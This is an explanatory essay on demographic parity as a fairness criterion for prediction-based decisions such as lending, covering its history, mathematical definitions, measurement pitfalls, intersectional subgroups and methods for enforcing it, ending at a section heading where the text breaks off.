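# Demographic parity as a fairness criterion, and its assumption that every link to a protected attribute is unfair

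## Predictions, protected attributes and groups that differ

Demographic parity is a standard of fairness for decisions based on statistical predictions, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a place at university. A decision rule meets the standard when the same share of people in every group, such as men and women or people of different races, receives the favourable decision. If a lender's model approves 60% of the applicants in one group and 40% of those in another, anyone who defines fairness as demographic parity has to call the model unfair, even without knowing anything else about the applicants.

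Many people would first ask why the percentages differ. The lender may dislike the second group. Employers may have underpaid its members for years, leaving them less able to repay. Its members may be just as able to repay as the first group, but their credit records may not show it. Or they may have chosen lower-paid work for their own reasons. Under demographic parity the difference is unfair in all four cases, and most of the argument about the criterion is over whether it should be treated that way.

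### The lending example

The examples from here on use the same lender, which has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 in each of two groups labelled 1 and 0. Group membership is the *protected attribute*, written A. A protected attribute, which many technical papers call a "sensitive attribute", is a characteristic such as sex or race that a decision should not depend on. The textbook chapter *Classification* limits the idea to socially important categories that have been the basis for systematic and unjustified bad treatment. US law has its own list, which includes race, sex, religion and disability.

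The lender has some *features* of each applicant: income, credit history, employment status and the size of the loan. It wants to predict the *outcome*, Y, which is whether the applicant will repay. In group 1, 600 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, and in group 0, 400 would. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' *base rates*. The lender cannot tell in advance who will repay, so it uses a model that turns the features into a *score*, R, an estimate of how likely repayment is. It then picks a *threshold* and approves everyone who scores above it. Each approval or rejection is a *decision*, Ŷ. Lenders can move the threshold with the state of the economy, as Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi note in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), so the same scores can lead to quite different numbers of loans from one year to the next. The share of a group that receives a loan is its *selection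 rate*, and the difference between two groups' selection rates is the *parity gap*.

A perfect model would approve the 600 people in group 1 who would repay, the 400 in group 0 who would, and nobody else. The selection rates would be 60% and 40%, a parity gap of 20 percentage points. These are the percentages in the opening question, so perfect prediction would also produce the pattern that looked suspicious there. More generally, no perfect classifier can satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ, as the online tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics* observes.

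The 600 and the 400 are people who really would repay, but actual lenders have only records, which can mismeasure the outcome. In the US Federal Reserve data that *Classification* analyses, a person counts as a bad risk after falling 90 days behind on a single account, or after acquiring a new collection agency account or an entry in the public records. These events are quite different from failing to repay the loan in question. Hiring data can be worse. If they show only whom managers chose to hire, then Y is itself a past human judgement, and Makhlouf and colleagues warn that it may carry the managers' bias.

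The lender also cannot cut the link between group and score by deleting A from the features, because other features act as *proxies*, meaning that they carry information about the protected attribute. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One such feature reveals very little, but a browsing history full of them is enough to guess a person's sex with fair accuracy. If sex helps to predict the outcome, a model trained for accuracy will tend to pick up that information from these features.

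### Three criteria that usually conflict

Demographic parity has two main rivals, and one sentence is enough for each criterion.

- **Demographic parity:** the selection rate is the same in every group.
- **Equalized odds:** among people with the same outcome, the chance of approval is the same in every group, so that group makes no difference to those who would repay and none to those who would not.
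- **Predictive parity:** among people with the same score or decision, the chance of repayment is the same in every group.

The perfect model satisfies equalized odds and predictive parity but fails demographic parity. Real models make mistakes and may satisfy fewer of these criteria. Suppose the lender's model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds because these rates are the same in both groups. It makes 480 good loans and 80 bad ones in group 1, and 320 good loans and 120 bad ones in group 0. Demographic parity fails because the selection rates are 56% and 44%. Predictive parity also fails, since about 86% of the approved applicants in group 1 would repay, compared with about 73% in group 0.

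Choosing different numbers would not help much. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Classification* proves that when base rates differ and the model is useful but imperfect, no two of the three criteria can hold together except in degenerate cases, so someone has to choose among them. Demographic parity is the only one that does not use Y. A lender accused of violating equalized odds or predictive parity can reply with facts about who repaid. Those facts are irrelevant under demographic parity, which is a defect if they are sound but makes the criterion attractive if they are not.

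The criterion goes by a confusing number of names. Makhlouf and colleagues list statistical parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness, and *Classification* adds disparate impact. Two of these need care. "Group fairness" is also a name for the whole family to which all three criteria belong, and "disparate impact" is a term of US discrimination law with a meaning of its own. (Equalized odds is also known as separation, and predictive parity as sufficiency.)

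### From fair tests to fair classifiers

These questions are older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by bodies that receive federal money, including universities. The tests that employers and colleges used to select people immediately came under scrutiny. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) trace the resulting statistical debate, which ran from about 1966 to 1976, and find in it several of the criteria that computer scientists later rediscovered.

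Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, called a test biased if predictions based on it were consistently too high or too low for members of some group. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed instead that groups should pass a test in proportion to the share of each group that would succeed. A lender who approves 600 people from group 1 and 400 from group 0 satisfies Thorndike's rule exactly.

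Also in 1971, Richard Darlington made such proposals comparable by restating each as a condition on the correlation between group membership and test score. Cleary's criterion requires this correlation to equal the correlation between group and outcome divided by the correlation between score and outcome. (Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that this restatement needs normally distributed variables.) Thorndike's criterion requires the group-score correlation to equal the group-outcome correlation. Darlington's third criterion, a relative of equalized odds, requires it to equal the product of the group-outcome and score-outcome correlations. The fourth requires the group-score correlation to be zero.

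Darlington drew a graph of the four conditions with the correlation between group and outcome fixed at 0.2, the same value as in the lending example. For a score that correlates 0.5 with the outcome, the four criteria require a correlation between group and score of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 respectively. Cleary's criterion, Thorndike's and the third all allow scores to differ between groups because outcomes differ. The fourth requires zero correlation between group and score, which is essentially demographic parity. It is slightly weaker, because two groups can have the same average score, and so zero correlation, while one group's scores are more spread out than the other's. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, the two conditions are equivalent.

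Darlington called this fourth criterion "starkly simple" and, as Hutchinson and Mitchell put it, did not dwell on it. Darlington ended by rejecting all four criteria, as Cole recorded in *Bias in Selection*, a paper of the early 1970s that compared six models of fair selection and argued for a precursor of equalized odds. Research on statistical definitions of test fairness more or less stopped after 1976. The definitions conflicted, and it had become clear that choosing between them was a value judgement that more statistics would not settle. Cole wrote in 2001 that some thirty years of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

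In December 2009, the data miners Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy presented *Building classifiers with independency constraints* at a workshop in Miami. They worried that a classifier trained on data with an undesirable dependence on some attribute would reproduce that dependence in its predictions. So they set the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute, and offered two solutions. Darlington had listed demographic parity as one criterion among several, but they treated it as a constraint to build into a model.

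Demographic parity was influential in the early years of the field, according to Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*. This is partly because it is often the easiest of the three criteria to handle mathematically, according to *Classification*, though that doesn't show that it is right. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues already judged parity desirable-looking but insufficient by itself in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011, presented at a conference in 2012). Equalized odds and predictive parity drew more of the attention after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of the risk scores that American courts use for defendants. Demographic parity is still widely used.

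### Three claims about unequal rates

People who object to a parity gap may be making any of three claims, and the literature often runs them together.

- Unequal selection rates are a sign of unfairness.
- Unequal selection rates are unfair in themselves.
- The decision-maker must remove the inequality.

A gap in selection rates can be evidence of unfairness without proving it. *Group Fairness Metrics* uses invented hiring data in which a model selects 23% of men, 15% of women and 11% of non-binary applicants. The tutorial concludes only that the low rates are a sign of possible harm and should be investigated, which seems right. Selection rates don't show what caused a gap, so the 20-point gap at the lender is equally consistent with a spiteful loan officer and a perfectly accurate model. Someone who also knows, for instance, that the two groups have the same base rate can infer far more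 from the same gap.

If unequal rates are unfair in themselves, no investigation is needed to establish unfairness. Read as a definition of fairness, demographic parity is close to the "quota model", one of six models that Cole compared. Under the quota model, a procedure is biased if it misses a proportion fixed beforehand. That proportion can be anything, such as half of all loans for each group however many people apply, whereas demographic parity ties each group's share of the loans to its share of the applicants. The two requirements coincide when each group has 1,000 applicants, but if only 500 people from group 0 had applied, equal rates would give that group a third of the loans instead of half. Cole acknowledges that the proportion comes from a value judgement. For demographic parity, the judgement would have to be something like the view that all groups have an equal claim on loans,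 and that no fact about why they differ can weaken it. This judgement relies on the assumption that every link to the protected attribute is unfair, whereas the claim that unequal rates are evidence of unfairness does not.

The remaining claim is about duty. When Hertweck and colleagues say that independence "should be used", they mean that somebody should enforce it on a model, though perhaps only in part, because other goals compete, such as business interests or the number of lives saved. An unfair gap may therefore not be worth closing completely. Closing it may also be someone else's responsibility. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, a survey by Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), borrows a distinction from moral philosophy between corrective justice, which holds between a wrongdoer and a victim, and distributive justice, which concerns how to share goods among many people.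 If group 0 repays less often because employers underpaid its members, the employers are responsible under corrective justice. Holding the lender responsible requires a distributive principle about loans, or some other reason why a lender should make up for what others did.

The duty can also exist without the intrinsic unfairness. In the model that Darlington preferred to all four criteria, the selector first considers whether there is special value in selecting members of a particular group. If there is, the selector decides openly how large it is, say k points, and treats a minority applicant with a predicted result of Y as the equal of a majority applicant with Y + k. This narrows the gap, and may close it, without anyone having to call the gap unfair. Similarly, Dwork and colleagues deny that parity is an adequate definition of fairness but supply a method for imposing it where an institution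 wants affirmative action.

In practice, people can easily go from treating unequal selection rates as evidence of discrimination to requiring more equal rates, without arguing for the change. US employment guidelines use the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for spotting selection rates that might indicate discrimination. Hertweck and colleagues cite research which found that vendors of hiring algorithms treat it as a hard constraint.

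## What it means for a prediction to be independent of a protected attribute

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, demographic parity is a single equation:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the chance of approval for an applicant from group 1 and the right side is the chance for an applicant from group 0. With more than two groups, the equation has to hold for every pair. For the perfect model in the lending example, the two sides are 0.6 and 0.4.

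A score can take many values, so it needs a more general condition, that R is independent of A (R ⊥ A). This means that scores have the same distribution in every group, so the share of people scoring between 0.3 and 0.4, or in any other range, is the same in each group. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) gives the equation and the general condition separate names, but the two are equivalent for a yes-or-no decision. For a score, the paper calls independence a strong criterion, since no aspect of the distribution may depend on the group.

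### What a decision reveals about the group

Half of the lender's applicants are from group 1, so a stranger who knows nothing else about an applicant should think it 50% likely that the applicant is from group 1. If the lender used the perfect model, 600 of the 1,000 approved applicants are from group 1, so learning that the applicant was approved would raise the probability to 60%, and learning of a rejection would lower it to 40%. Under demographic parity it stays at 50% either way, because group 1 makes up the same share of the approved, of the rejected and of all applicants. Dwork and colleagues count this among parity's desirable features.

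*Mutual information* measures how much the stranger learns. It is the amount, in bits, that one variable reveals about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. *INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) uses this equivalence to turn demographic parity into a quantity that a computer can minimise. It uses mutual information rather than a correlation coefficient, which picks up only linear dependence. For the perfect model, the mutual information is about 0.03 bits, whereas it would be 1 bit for a decision that revealed every applicant's group. A gap of 20 percentage points is therefore quite a weak signal about any one person.

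Dwork and colleagues define parity through the *total variation distance* between the groups' distributions of decisions. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' rates for each possible decision. For the perfect model, the groups differ by 0.2 in approvals and by 0.2 in rejections, so the distance is 0.2. When there are only two possible decisions, the distance always equals the parity gap.

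When there are three or more possible decisions, the total variation distance can detect differences between groups that have the same approval rate. Say the lender offers cheap loans and expensive loans. In group 1, 40% of applicants get a cheap loan, 20% get an expensive one and 40% get nothing. In group 0 the figures are 20%, 40% and 40%. Both groups have an approval rate of 60%, but the total variation distance is 0.2 because group 0 gets expensive loans more often.

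### Why equal averages are not enough

Two groups can have the same average score but different approval rates. Developers often compare only the averages, which is easier than comparing whole distributions. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.5, while half of group 1 scores 0.2 and the other half scores 0.8. Both averages are 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6, a lender approves nobody in group 0 and 50% of group 1. With a threshold of 0.4, it approves everyone in group 0 and still 50% of group 1, so the gap is again 50 percentage points but now favours group 0.

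This happens with real data too. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on American census survey data about employment, and penalised one network for any difference between the average scores of men and women. The penalty removed most of that difference, but the distributions of men's and women's scores still had different shapes.

Comparing selection rates avoids the problem only at the threshold where somebody makes the comparison. Han and colleagues give a tiny example with four people, two of whom score 0.35 and 0.55 and belong to one group, while the other two score 0.45 and 0.65 and belong to the other. A threshold of 0.5 selects one person from each group. A threshold of 0.6 selects nobody from the first group and half of the second. (The paper prints this last gap as 0.67, but it is 0.5.)

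*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *strong demographic parity* for the requirement that the score itself be independent of the attribute. If the two groups have identical score distributions, any threshold the lender applies to both groups produces equal selection rates.

The strong version matters when the threshold may change or the score has other uses. Lenders move their thresholds, and universities have to adjust theirs as the numbers of places and applicants change. A lender that kept its threshold fixed and used the score for nothing else could satisfy demographic parity in its decisions without the strong version. Some scores are never compared with a threshold. An insurance premium, for example, is a prediction that people pay directly, and *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) includes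 *strong demographic parity* among its definitions. If the scores above set premiums, everyone in group 0 would pay a middling price, and people in group 1 would pay either very little or a great deal. Oneto and Chiappa (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that for numerical predictions demographic parity commonly means equal averages, which they consider too limited.

Averaging the parity gap over all thresholds from 0 to 1 measures how far scores are from strong parity. In the example, the gap is 50 points for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.8 and zero elsewhere, so the average is 0.3. Jiang and colleagues prove that this average equals the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, which is the smallest average distance one group's scores must move to match the other group's. Here, every member of group 1 has to move by 0.3 to reach 0.5. Han and colleagues propose the area between the groups' cumulative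 distribution curves, which gives the same number.

Total variation distance is less useful for scores. It is 1 in this example, the largest possible value, because no score occurs in both groups. It would still be 1 if group 1 scored 0.499 and 0.501, even though hardly any threshold would then lead to a difference in loans.

### Gaps and ratios

*Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025) observes that exact parity is nearly always out of reach when the predictions must also be useful, so people report how far a model is from parity. The usual measures are the difference between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) gives the formulas. One can always divide the smaller rate by the larger, which avoids having to choose which group's rate is the numerator. A ratio of 1 means parity.

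The two measures can disagree badly:

| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 90% and 95% | 5 points | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In the first row, members of one group are half as likely to be approved. In the second row, the approval rates are almost equal, but members of one group are twice as likely to be rejected. The gap is the same in both rows whether one counts approvals or rejections, but the ratio depends on the choice, so anyone who reports a ratio also has to report which decision was counted. This problem arises in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which compares models across several fields. Its law school data record who passes the bar exam, so a low ratio is bad for minority applicants, but its lending data record who defaults, so a high ratio is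 bad for them.

The same paper treats a gap below 0.1 as broadly acceptable, but notes that this is a convention among researchers and not a legal standard. Both rows of the table pass this test easily, but the first row fails the four-fifths rule from US employment guidelines, and the second passes it only if one counts approvals. So I am inclined to distrust any single cut-off, since a gap of 5 points means little until one knows how common the decision is.

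In real systems, the gap between two groups' rates and the ratio of those rates can diverge widely. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026), in *FairLens*, asked eight vision-language models questions about photographs of faces and counted how often each model gave an adverse answer, such as attributing an illness not visible in the picture. On the healthcare questions, InternVL3 gave adverse answers for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces, a gap of 0.8 points but a ratio of nine to one. Llama-3.2-Vision gave adverse answers for 46.2% of women and 58.0% of men, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3 to one.

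However, a single answer could change the nine-to-one ratio substantially. The test set had 171 Asian faces and six healthcare questions that counted, for a total of 1,026 answers, so a rate of 0.1% is about one adverse answer. A second adverse answer would have roughly halved the ratio, which would have been undefined if there had been none. Khazaie and colleagues acknowledge that they report no confidence intervals.

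Gaps are noisy in small samples as well. If a lender's rule gives every applicant in both groups a 50% chance of approval, and 50 people from each group apply, chance alone will produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more about 37% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, 95% of gaps will be smaller than about 4.4 points. A small lender can therefore fail the 0.1 convention with a rule that satisfies demographic parity, or pass it by luck with one that doesn't.

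The ratio of selection rates also affects how much a decision reveals about group membership. If two groups are the same size and have selection rates of 5% and 10%, a third of the approved applicants come from the first group and two thirds from the second. An approved applicant is therefore twice as likely to belong to the second group, although the rates differ by only 5 points. Dwork and colleagues state that if the total variation distance between the groups' decisions is at most ε, then the chances that a person with a given decision belongs to one group or the other also differ by at most ε. That can't be right in general, since the distance in this example is 5 points and the chances for an approved applicant differ by 33. It does hold for exact parity between groups of equal size.

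With more than two groups, there are several gaps to report. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, subtract the lowest selection rate from the highest. This gives 12 percentage points for the invented hiring data in the previous section, where the rates are 23%, 15% and 11%. Other researchers compare each group with the whole population, which makes the same inequality look smaller. Under the perfect lending model, group 0's rate is 20 points below group 1's but only 10 points below the overall rate of 50%.

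### Parity by sex and by race, but not by both

A model can treat men and women equally, and Black and white people equally, while treating Black women terribly. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate this with a population that divides equally into four groups. With 250 applicants in each, a lender could make these decisions:

| | Men | Women | Approval rate by race |
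|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 250 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 250 | 250 of 250 | 50% |
| Approval rate by sex | 50% | 50% | |

The margins of the table show perfect parity, but the gap between the cells inside it is as large as possible.

The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues report similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes evidence that common fairness methods often satisfy the constraint for single attributes but leave substantial violations at their intersections. The problem also has a legal history. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) describes the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's analysis of failed lawsuits by Black women. The plaintiffs could not establish sex discrimination, because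 white women did not suffer it, or race discrimination, because Black men did not.

The formal remedy is to let A stand for the combination of sex and race, with four values instead of two. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) explains that parity across the combinations guarantees parity for each attribute separately. The approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women and white women, and likewise for men. If all four rates are equal, every such average is equal too.

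In practice, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 subgroups, so a lender with 2,000 applicants would have about two people in each on average. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) warns that dividing people this finely loses the statistical power that made groups attractive. Kearns and colleagues, however, say that the amount of data required grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

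The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their measure multiplies each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's share of the population. This product is easy to estimate for a tiny subgroup because it must be small. But this also means that severe treatment of a few people has little effect on the measure. A subgroup with 1% of the applicants and an approval rate 50 points below the average contributes 0.005, while a subgroup with half of the applicants and a shortfall of 2 points contributes 0.01.

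No one can demand parity for every conceivable subgroup, because the people the lender rejected are a subgroup with an approval rate of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that fairly simple rules can pick out from the protected attributes. Somebody still has to choose those attributes, and Mitchell and colleagues note that even the racial groups that matter often vary with cultural context.

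### Equal rates among whom?

A selection rate is a share of some population, and the equation does not specify which one. So far the population has been the applicants. Suppose each group has 10,000 residents, and 1,000 people apply from group 1 but only 500 from group 0. The base rates are still 60% and 40%, so 600 applicants from group 1 and 200 from group 0 would repay. The lender can identify the applicants who would repay and prefers them, but it approves half of each group's applicants, or 500 people from group 1 and 250 from group 0.

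| Population | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| All residents | 5% | 2.5% |
| Applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Applicants who would repay | 83% | 100% |

The same loans satisfy demographic parity among applicants, favour group 1 among residents and favour group 0 among the people who would repay. Group 0's 250 loans go to all 200 of its members who would repay and to 50 others. Each row correctly describes the loans for a different population. Requiring parity only among people who would repay imposes half of equalized odds, and restricting the population in other ways leads to the conditional versions of parity.

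Applicants are the usual choice of population because the lender has data on them and makes decisions about them. But unfairness may occur before anyone applies. A lender may send its offers mainly to group 1, or its staff may discourage people from group 0 when they first enquire. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of risk assessment before a criminal trial, where the population is the people the police have arrested. If the police target a racial minority, equal release rates among those arrested do not correct the unfair targeting. A lender could also narrow its parity gap by discouraging weak applicants from group 0, since this would raise the selection rate among those who remain.

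Using all residents avoids this, but it holds the lender responsible for everything that affects who applies, including whether people want a loan. The right population depends on which stage of the process one is judging, and a careful audit would probably report results for more than one.

### What the formula leaves out

Baer and colleagues use the term "oblivious" for criteria that depend only on the protected attribute, the prediction and the outcome, not on the features or how the model uses them. Demographic parity does not depend on the outcome either. The lender in the original example could approve half of each group by picking the 500 applicants most likely to repay, by drawing lots, or by picking carefully in group 1 and drawing lots in group 0. All three policies satisfy demographic parity, but they would lead to very different numbers of unpaid loans.

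An advantage of demographic parity is that a journalist or regulator can calculate the parity gap knowing only who applied, who got a loan and which group each person belongs to. They don't need access to the model or a theory of creditworthiness, and they don't have to wait years to see who repays.

Whether a prediction is independent of a protected attribute does not depend on the features or on why the groups' results differ or match. This is why all four explanations of the lender's gap led to the same verdict earlier. Baer and colleagues point out that an attribute can influence a result along two routes that cancel exactly. For example, a model might lower group 0's scores for short credit histories and raise them by the same amount for low rents, which would leave the scores independent of the group. They consider exact cancellation unusual unless someone has constructed the variables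 carefully, but a developer who adjusts a model until the parity gap disappears may be creating such a cancellation.

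## How a model is made to satisfy demographic parity

Deleting A from the data, or *blindness*, does not generally produce demographic parity, partly because proxies for A remain. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, consider the extreme case, in which A can be calculated exactly from the other features. A model can then reproduce any rule that uses A by calculating A from those features. A handful of loan features is unlikely to contain a complete *redundant encoding* of this kind, but rich data come closer. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, cite a series of studies in which researchers recovered patients' demographic groups from medical imaging models that had not been trained to predict them.

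Even if the lender also deleted every feature that was useful only for guessing the group, blindness would still not produce demographic parity. The groups repay at different rates, so anything that predicts repayment carries some information about the group, and a perfect blind model would still leave the 20-point gap.

*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) used Adult, a standard collection of US census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and found that removing the protected attribute made no difference to fairness. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) reports that the attribute still had an influence after it was deleted in a benchmark of 21 datasets, although the benchmark included only datasets in which the attribute mattered for prediction.

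Developers therefore have to reduce the gap directly. Oneto and Chiappa group the methods for doing this by whether they change the data before training, the training process, or the model's outputs afterwards. The methods that change the outputs are the easiest to understand.

### A separate threshold for each group

The lender can keep its model and give each group its own threshold. It ranks the applicants within each group by score, picks a common selection rate, and approves that share from the top of each ranking, so nobody is approved ahead of a higher-scoring member of their own group. The highest-scoring people it would otherwise have rejected in group 0 now get loans, and the lowest-scoring people it would otherwise have approved in group 1 no longer do.

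Lipton and colleagues, adapting earlier work by Corbett-Davies and others, prove that no other rule reaches parity with fewer mistakes if the scores are accurate probabilities. Rejecting someone with a 55% chance of repaying lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.1, compared with 0.8 for someone with a 90% chance. Changing the decisions in borderline cases therefore closes the gap with the fewest mistakes.

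Parity does not settle what the common rate should be. If the lender starts from the perfect model, with 1,000 applicants in each group, its options include these:

| Common selection rate | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | No change | 200 people who would not repay gain a loan |
| 50% | 100 people who would repay lose a loan | 100 people who would not repay gain a loan |
| 40% | 200 people who would repay lose a loan | No change |

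All three options satisfy demographic parity equally well, and each changes 200 decisions, all mistakenly. But at 60% the lender loses money on bad loans, while at 40% creditworthy applicants from group 1 are refused loans. Lipton and colleagues point out that a lender can add a "do no harm" condition, under which nobody in the disadvantaged group loses an approval. In this example, that condition rules out any common rate below 40%.

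The lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides, which the law may not allow.

### Matching scores by rank

Setting a separate threshold for each group equalises selection rates for only one decision. A lender that wants strong demographic parity, so that it can use the scores to set prices or apply any threshold, has to change the scores themselves. The usual method is *quantile matching*. Suppose the 70th percentile is a score of 640 in group 0 and 700 in group 1. If the groups are the same size, applicants at the 70th percentile of either group receive the average, 670. Once the lender has done this at every percentile, the two groups have identical score distributions.

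Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, give the general formula. For a person in group a with score r, the new score is

Σ p_b · Q_b(F_a(r))

where the sum runs over all groups b. F_a(r) is the share of the person's own group that scores r or less, Q_b turns that rank back into a score in group b, and p_b is group b's share of the population. If group 1 had 80% of the applicants, both people in the example would receive 0.8 × 700 + 0.2 × 640 = 688.

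The method comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little change as possible. Chzhen and colleagues prove that it gives the groups the same distribution with the smallest average squared change from the best unconstrained prediction. The shared distribution is a kind of average of the groups' distributions, called a *Wasserstein barycenter*.

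At every rank where the groups differ, the person from the lower-scoring group gets a higher score and the person from the higher-scoring group gets a lower one. Whether anyone gains or loses a loan depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 650, the person who had 640 gains a loan and the person who had 700 keeps theirs. With a threshold of 690, the person who had 700 loses a loan and nobody at that rank gains one.

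If the numbers are salaries, everyone in the lower-paid group gets a rise and everyone in the higher-paid group a cut. When an 80% majority earns 700 and the minority earns 640, everyone ends up on 688. Four people lose 12 for each person who gains 48, so the total wage bill doesn't change. Chzhen and colleagues calculate that equalising a pair, one from each group, costs an employer extra when the majority is better paid. This is true of the pair, whose combined pay rises by 36, but not of the whole workforce.

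Weighting the average by group size changes the smaller group's scores more than the larger group's. *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity* (2020) uses an equal-weight average instead. Both scores then become 670 regardless of group size, and each changes by the same amount.

### A penalty during training

Training normally means adjusting a model to make its errors small. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observe that many fairness methods simply add a term and minimise

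error + λ × unfairness

For demographic parity, the unfairness term measures how far the predictions are from being independent of the protected attribute A. If λ, the weight on this term, is zero, the model is trained in the ordinary way. A larger λ brings the predictions closer to independence but allows more errors.

The weighted sum can miss useful compromises. Say a lender could train three models: one with 10% errors and a 20-point gap, one with 16% errors and an 11-point gap, and one with 20% errors and no gap. No value of λ selects the middle model. It beats the first only if λ is above about 0.67, and beats the third only if λ is below about 0.36. Wei and Niethammer propose minimising the larger of the two weighted terms instead of their sum, which can reach such models. (Choosing between the two extreme models by lot for each applicant would give the same 11-point gap with only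 14.5% errors, but applicants might reasonably object.)

Training algorithms that work by small adjustments cannot minimise the parity gap directly, because selection rates change in jumps, when somebody's score crosses the threshold. Developers use substitutes, such as the correlation between the score and A, but a small correlation does not guarantee a small gap. Lipton and colleagues tried one such method, by Zafar and others, on five public datasets. It brought the ratio of the groups' selection rates close to 1 on only one. On the other four the ratio was between 0.29 and 0.85, and on two of those it was slightly worse than without the method. Group thresholds reached almost exact parity on four of the five datasets at the same accuracy. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that some of the shortfall is due to the method's approximations.

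A penalty makes it harder to tell who gains and who loses, because it changes how much weight the model puts on each feature. If short credit histories are more common in group 0, the model may learn to give them less weight. Everyone with a short credit history then gains, including members of group 1, while a member of group 0 with a long history may lose.

### Representations that hide the group

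Another approach is to transform the features before any prediction. One model, the encoder, turns each applicant's features into a list of numbers called a *representation*, Z, and a second model predicts the outcome from Z alone. If Z has the same distribution in both groups, so does anything calculated from it, including the predictions, which therefore satisfy demographic parity. The same representation could then serve several purposes, such as approving loans and setting credit limits.

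In *adversarial* training, developers also train a third model to predict the protected attribute A from the encoder's output Z, and adjust the encoder until the predictions are no better than chance. Other methods penalise differences between the groups' distributions of Z.

Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods leave a good deal of demographic information in the representation. The method that worked best in their tests, Fair Normalizing Flows, cut the parity gap from 40 percentage points to 4 on the Adult data and from 30 to 1 on a Dutch dataset. New models trained to recover the group from the Adult representation still scored 0.58, down from 0.93, where guessing would score 0.5. The small remaining gaps suggest that decisions can come close to parity even if the encoder does not hide the group perfectly.

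When base rates differ, making the groups' scores match overall makes them differ among people with the same outcome. At the lender, people who would repay will usually get higher scores if they are from group 0 than if they are from group 1. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that some loss of accuracy is then inevitable.

### Reaching parity without seeing the group

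Penalties and learned representations appeal to developers partly because they can use A during training without the finished model needing it as an input. A lender, for example, never has to ask an applicant's race or sex. Lipton and colleagues argue that this arrangement faces a dilemma.

If the other features fully encode A, a sufficiently flexible model will reconstruct A and imitate group thresholds, because these are the most accurate way to reach parity. The lender then still treats the groups differently, but less openly. If the features only partly encode A, the model has to favour people who resemble members of the disadvantaged group, possibly using features unrelated to the outcome. Developers have an incentive to add features that predict A and nothing else, since these make parity easier to reach.

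Lipton and colleagues illustrate the second case with 2,000 simulated job applicants. Past hiring depended only on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women 5. Women also had longer hair. An ordinary model trained on these records hired women at 26% of the rate for men. Lipton and colleagues then applied the method by Zafar and others, which raised the figure to 105%, close to parity, but did so by favouring long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience were rejected because their hair was short, and several long-haired men were hired who would not have been on experience alone.

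An employer would have no good reason to give a model data on hair length, and Lipton and colleagues call this a toy example. They also used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and research interests, predicted gender only slightly better than chance. Training the model for parity changed its decisions on 43 students from admission to rejection. Five of these students were women, all with features more typical of male applicants.

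Five is a small number, and the discrimination was artificial, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur with ordinary features, but not how common it is. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) describes what the effect would mean for applicants. The model favours people in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over people in subfields such as machine learning. A woman applying to study machine learning would be at a disadvantage because few women had done so before her.

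Group thresholds avoid these problems because the lender can see each applicant's group, so it can help members of group 0 directly, without guessing who they are.

### Drift towards the majority

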